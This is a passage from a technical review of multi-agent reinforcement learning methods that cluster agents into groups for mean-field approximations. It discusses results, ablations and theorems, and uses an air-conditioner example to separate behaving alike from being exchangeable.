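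They tested this version in a predator-prey game with two teams of 45 predators and two teams of 90 prey. The prey are faster, but only the predators can attack from a distance. The team with the most survivors wins. In 800 games, each of the four algorithms controlled each team 200 times. The clustering method won more often than Q-learning with a single mean, the mean-field actor-critic and independent Q-learning. It won less often than multi-type Q-learning had in the games with known types. In training, it had no advantage for the first 600 episodes, but it converged after about 1,300, compared with about 1,700 for the others.

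Predators attack more and prey move more, so their actions are easy to tell apart. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering can misidentify types, but they do not report how often it did so in this game or how well the algorithm would have played with the true types.

Clustering by action suits the method's error bounds, which depend on how far actions lie from their group's mean. K-means makes these distances small, but the group means can still be a poor summary. Suppose the buffer holds one action, an agent's neighbours are 100 machines that either run or idle, and there are two groups. K-means puts the running machines in one group and the idle ones in the other. Every action then equals its group's mean, but the two means are the same whether 10 machines run or 90. The Q-function does not receive the group sizes, so it loses the proportion of machines running, which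 a single mean over all the neighbours would have kept.

Subramanian and colleagues also argue that the only drawback of using too many groups is extra computation. However, each extra mean action enlarges the Q-function's input, so the agents need more experience to learn the function.

### Groups that matter only during training

Yu (2023), in *Hierarchical Mean-Field Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Multiagent Systems*, clusters observations as well as actions and regroups the agents at the start of each episode. Each agent chooses actions using only a local Q-function, which depends on its own observation and action. During training, the value of a group is a weighted sum of its members' local Q-functions plus a term that depends on the group's average observation and action. An attention mechanism sets the weights by learning how much each agent matters. In cooperative tasks,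 a second level of training fits the sum of the groups' average-based terms to the total reward of the population.

The method also penalises an agent whose policy differs from the average policy of its group. This makes the group's average more representative, but similar behaviour within a group is then partly a result of the training, so it is not independent evidence that the agents belong together. The derivation also assumes that all members of a group have the same value function, and it does not prove convergence.

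Yu tested the method on four tasks:

- 6 agents spreading out over 6 landmarks,
- 20 pursuers chasing an evader twice as fast as they are,
- 200 agents fighting 100 stronger enemies,
- 100 agents deciding whether to go to a bar, where each visitor gains 1 if at most 60 come and loses 1 otherwise.

The method did better than the baselines in all four tasks, including mean-field Q-learning in the battle. In the bar game it came close to the best possible average of 0.6, while every baseline failed. Two groups worked better than three for the 6 agents, and larger populations needed more groups, but the number of groups made little difference in the bar game.

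### Bi-level mean field: grouping by learned features

Actions and observations can be noisy, so Zheng and colleagues, in *Bi-level Mean Field*, cluster agents by learned features instead. They train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each agent's state, observation and action into a short random code. One term in the training loss favors codes from which a second network can reconstruct the agent's state and action, and another favors codes that help predict rewards and future values. At set intervals, K-means divides the agents by their codes into a preset number of groups.

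Each agent's Q-function has the form

Q_j(s, a_j, ā_own, ā_others),

where ā_own is the mean action of its neighbours in its own group and ā_others is a weighted average of the other groups' mean actions. An attention mechanism again sets the weights. The Q-function therefore takes two averages however many groups there are, whereas multi-type Q-learning takes one per group. This keeps the input short, but it merges all the other groups into one average.

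Zheng and colleagues tested their method in three environments. In the first, 50 firefighters with fixed positions protect 50 burning houses. In the second, 25 pursuers try to tag 50 targets, and in the third, two teams of 64 fight each other. The baselines were Q-learning and actor-critic methods, each with and without a single mean action, and GAT-MF, which weights individual neighbours by attention. The new method achieved the highest final scores in all three environments. In the firefighting task, its lead over GAT-MF was small, but it also took 31% less time and used 16% less memory.

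They then tested agents in larger battles than those they had trained for. These are the average rewards over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Agents in the battle | Actor-critic | Actor-critic with one mean | Bi-level mean field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 306 ± 23 | 318 ± 29 | 397 ± 15 |
| 288 | 566 ± 182 | 551 ± 68 | 613 ± 170 |
| 512 | 964 ± 373 | 1,019 ± 145 | 1,189 ± 348 |

The lead is clear with 128 agents. In the larger battles it is smaller than the standard deviation, so three runs are too few to establish it.

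One ablation comes close to isolating the effect of the grouping: without the group assignment module, the method learned more slowly in the battle and ended with a lower score. The main text does not describe how this version assigns agents to groups, so it is unclear whether it uses random groups or none. Replacing the variational autoencoder with an ordinary autoencoder, which has no random codes, also lowered the score. Above a certain number of groups, adding more made little difference, so we cannot infer the correct number from the score.

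The paper also proves that if the Q-function is a sum of pairwise terms, with one weight for each pair of groups, then using the two averages causes an error between −2L and 2L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. The proof assumes that members of a group act almost alike, but this assumption is unnecessary. As with a single mean, averaging is exact whenever the pairwise form holds for the chosen groups, even if the groups are random. Better clustering does not tighten the bound, so the bound is not evidence that the groups are correct.

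### Groups can help when all agents are exchangeable

In the bar game, all agents have the same options and payoffs, and only the number of visitors matters. The correct grouping is therefore a single subpopulation, so Yu's near-optimal score is not evidence that the clustering found real differences. Each agent's separate local Q-function may have been enough for 60 agents to learn to go and 40 to stay at home. The learners in Yu's other tasks are also all of one kind, and so are the members of each team in the battle of Zheng and colleagues.

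Clustering can still help in such tasks by recording which agents are in which situation. In the earlier example with two running machines, the overall mean action does not show whether they are cooling the warm rooms or the comfortable ones. If an algorithm groups the machines by the current state of their rooms, the mean action of each group shows this, and the means and group sizes together give the exact counts of state-action pairs. But a machine changes group as soon as its room cools down, so these groups describe temporary states, not permanent subpopulations.

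### Mean-Field Diffuser: subdivision without subpopulations

In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) use "subdivision" to mean something different. Their method learns from recorded data and plans for up to 10,000 agents. It assumes that all agents have the same dynamics and rewards, and it does not infer types. Li and colleagues leave heterogeneous agents to future work.

The method is a diffusion model, trained to remove random noise that has been added to recorded trajectories. Training favours trajectories with high rewards. To plan, the model starts with pure noise and gradually turns it into trajectories. Each agent executes the first action of its trajectory, and then planning starts again.

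A joint model of a battle with 1,000 agents would have to generate about 3.1 million numbers, because a single agent's 100-step trajectory contains 3,110. The network instead processes one trajectory at a time and adds an interaction term, the mean field, which averages a learned pairwise effect over all the other trajectories. Subdivision reduces the computation further. The planner starts with about √N noisy trajectories, or 32 for 1,000 agents, and splits them as the noise disappears until each agent has its own.

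Li and colleagues recorded four datasets of varying quality in each of three environments, using policies trained with mean-field Q-learning. With 1,000 agents, their method had the highest score in 10 of the 12 cases, and with 10,000 in 11. These are some scores for 1,000 agents and data from half-trained policies, where 0 is the level of random actions and 100 that of the fully trained policy:

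| Method | Ising model | Battle | Gaussian squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diffusion model per agent | 74.3 | 49.8 | 46.3 |
| Mean-field Q-learning on recorded data | 83.5 | 62.1 | 71.6 |
| Mean-field diffusion without value weighting | 84.6 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
| Mean-Field Diffuser | 87.9 | 75.8 | 83.5 |
| The same, without the interaction term | 76.2 | 53.1 | 42.7 |
| The same, without subdivision | 84.5 | 71.2 | 80.4 |

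In the ablation, the interaction term matters far more than subdivision, which adds 3.7 points on average. The main benefit of subdivision is speed. In the battle, it cuts the time for a planning step from 2.1 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

The battle has two teams, but the method takes this division as an input. It plans for each team separately and treats the other team's distribution as given.

Li and colleagues bound the loss relative to the best policy. One term of the bound, of order H²/√N for planning horizon H, comes from the mean-field approximation. Other terms depend on the network's training error and on how far the recorded behaviour is from good behaviour, and do not grow with N. The theorem requires an exchangeable population and limits how much errors can grow over the horizon. Their measurements imply that errors grow at most about tenfold. If the recordings mixed two makes of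 air conditioner, the theorem would not apply, and the network might give one make a plan that works only for the other.

### Behaving alike is not the same as being exchangeable

Suppose a building has 50 air conditioners of make A and 50 of make B, each with a low and a high setting. On low, either make cools its room with probability 0.6. On high, make A succeeds with probability 0.9, but make B often trips a fuse and succeeds with probability only 0.1. A cool room is worth 1. The low setting costs 0.1, and the high setting costs 0.5 because of a surcharge. Later the grid operator cuts the surcharge, and the high setting costs only 0.2. The expected rewards are:

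| Make | Low | High, before the cut | High, after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Before the cut, every machine should run on low. If they all do, the data from the two makes have the same distribution, so no clustering algorithm can separate them, however much data it has. After the cut, make A should switch to high and make B should stay on low, which gives an average reward of 0.6. A single policy shared by both makes can earn at most 0.5. If that policy is chosen based on a few trials of the high setting on make A machines, it will switch every machine to high and earn 0.3.

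The group's mean action is also a poor summary. When half the machines run on high and half on low, the expected number of cool rooms is 75 if make A is on high and 35 if make B is. The two makes were never exchangeable, because exchangeability depends on what would happen under every action, including untried ones.

Clustering can also make the opposite mistake and separate agents that are exchangeable. Clustering by action would do this in the earlier example, where two exchangeable agents had to choose different actions. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (2022) criticises a grouping method for overlooking that agents of the same type may take on different functions during training. Those differences matter when deciding which agents should share a policy, but two identical soldiers remain exchangeable even if one has learned to act as a decoy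 and the other to shoot.

### When groups change during training

Regrouping also changes the meaning of a Q-function's inputs. Suppose 90% of the machines in group 1 and 10% of those in group 2 are running. If K-means swaps the two group numbers at the next step, the inputs change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), although no machine has changed state. The algorithm of Subramanian and colleagues has no step that matches new groups with old ones. It also stores past mean actions for later training, so the network learns from averages over groups that no longer exist. Their convergence theorem does not cover this case because it assumes fixed subpopulations.

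Zheng and colleagues also store old averages, but their inputs refer to an agent's own group and to the other groups, so how the groups are numbered matters less. Yu's algorithm stores individual observations and actions, so it can compute new averages from them. But each group has its own value function, whose target changes when agents join or leave the group.

*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the numbering problem in a method that shares policies within groups but uses no mean field. After each regrouping, the method matches the new groups with the old ones to decide which policy each agent inherits. In tasks where agents spread out over landmarks, the reward was almost the same whether the method regrouped agents every 20 updates or every 2,000.

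*HYGMA* (2025) clusters agents by their state histories and proves that, under its update rule, the groups stop changing after a finite time. Learning then no longer has to adjust to changing groups, but the groups can still be wrong.

### Tests against a known partition

None of the papers on the mean-field methods above compares the learned groups with a known partition, but two studies of policy sharing do.

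*Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) clusters the agents once, before they learn any policy. All agents first act at random. An encoder then turns each agent's identity into a short code, and a decoder uses this code, the agent's observation and its action to predict the next observation and reward. The encoder receives only the identity, so the code can only carry information about how the agent differs from others.

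K-means on these codes recovered the known types in every run of every environment. The tests included coloured agents that could not see their own colour and warehouse robots that earned rewards for different shelves. The correct number of types could also be identified with a standard index of cluster quality. In the largest warehouse task, with 16 robots of two types, sharing a policy within each group earned 32.3, compared with 21.3 for a single network that received each robot's index.

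Random actions would also distinguish the two makes. Trying the high setting five times on each machine and going by the majority result would misidentify fewer than 1% of them. But random actions reveal only differences that appear while the agents are exploring. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that agents may look alike early on and diverge later, and suggest repeating the clustering with newer data.

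Their method also considers only what happens to an agent, not how the agent affects others. Suppose two machines are identical except that one blows its waste heat into a neighbour's room. The two machines may have the same observations and rewards, in which case the method would group them together even though they are not exchangeable.

Hu, Pu and colleagues therefore measure how agents affect others as well as how they respond, and they separate differences in policies from differences in dynamics and rewards. But their formal definition of a difference in response is too strict for testing exchangeability. It compares two agents' next states in the same joint state, so two identical air conditioners count as different when one room is warm and the other comfortable. A test of exchangeability has to swap the two agents' states and actions before comparing their next states.

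In the spreading tasks, with 15 or 30 agents of three or five types, the measured distances closely matched the known types. The results from the computer game StarCraft were mixed. Two scenarios, MMM and MMM2, use the same team of seven marines, two marauders and a medivac, which heals the others. The distances matched the unit types in MMM2, the harder scenario, but often not in MMM. Hu, Pu and colleagues conclude that differences between agents depend on how they interact with their environment. But a medivac is not exchangeable with a marine in either scenario. The distances come from data collected during training, so they may miss differences that do not show up in the agents' current behaviour.

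### What theorems say about recovering the groups

Exact recovery is possible under stronger conditions. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (2022) considers trajectories from K unknown Markov decision processes with |S| states. Up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the processes, K²|S| trajectories are enough to label every one correctly, provided each is about K^1.5 times as long as the process takes to forget its starting state. Going from two processes to eight therefore multiplies the sufficient number of trajectories by 16 and their length by eight.

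The processes must differ at state-action pairs that occur often in the data. The two makes of air conditioner violate this condition before the surcharge falls, because nobody uses the high setting. The model also treats each trajectory as a separate process, but agents in a mean-field system influence one another. *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (2025) studies the simpler case without actions.

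Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023) do allow interactions in *Learning Regularized Graphon Mean-Field Games with Unknown Graphons*. Their agents share the same dynamics and rewards but have different positions in an unknown graphon, which the learner estimates from the states, actions and rewards of N sampled agents. When the positions are known, the error bound contains a term of order 1/√N that more data from the same agents cannot reduce. When they are unknown, learning takes about N log N times as much data, a factor that is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to order N agents. Even then, the learner can identify positions only up to relabelling, since moving all agents and changing the graphon to match gives the same game. For a block graphon, the learner could therefore find which agents belong together, but the block numbers would be arbitrary. The theorem does not cover agents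 that also differ in their own dynamics or rewards, as the two makes of air conditioner do.
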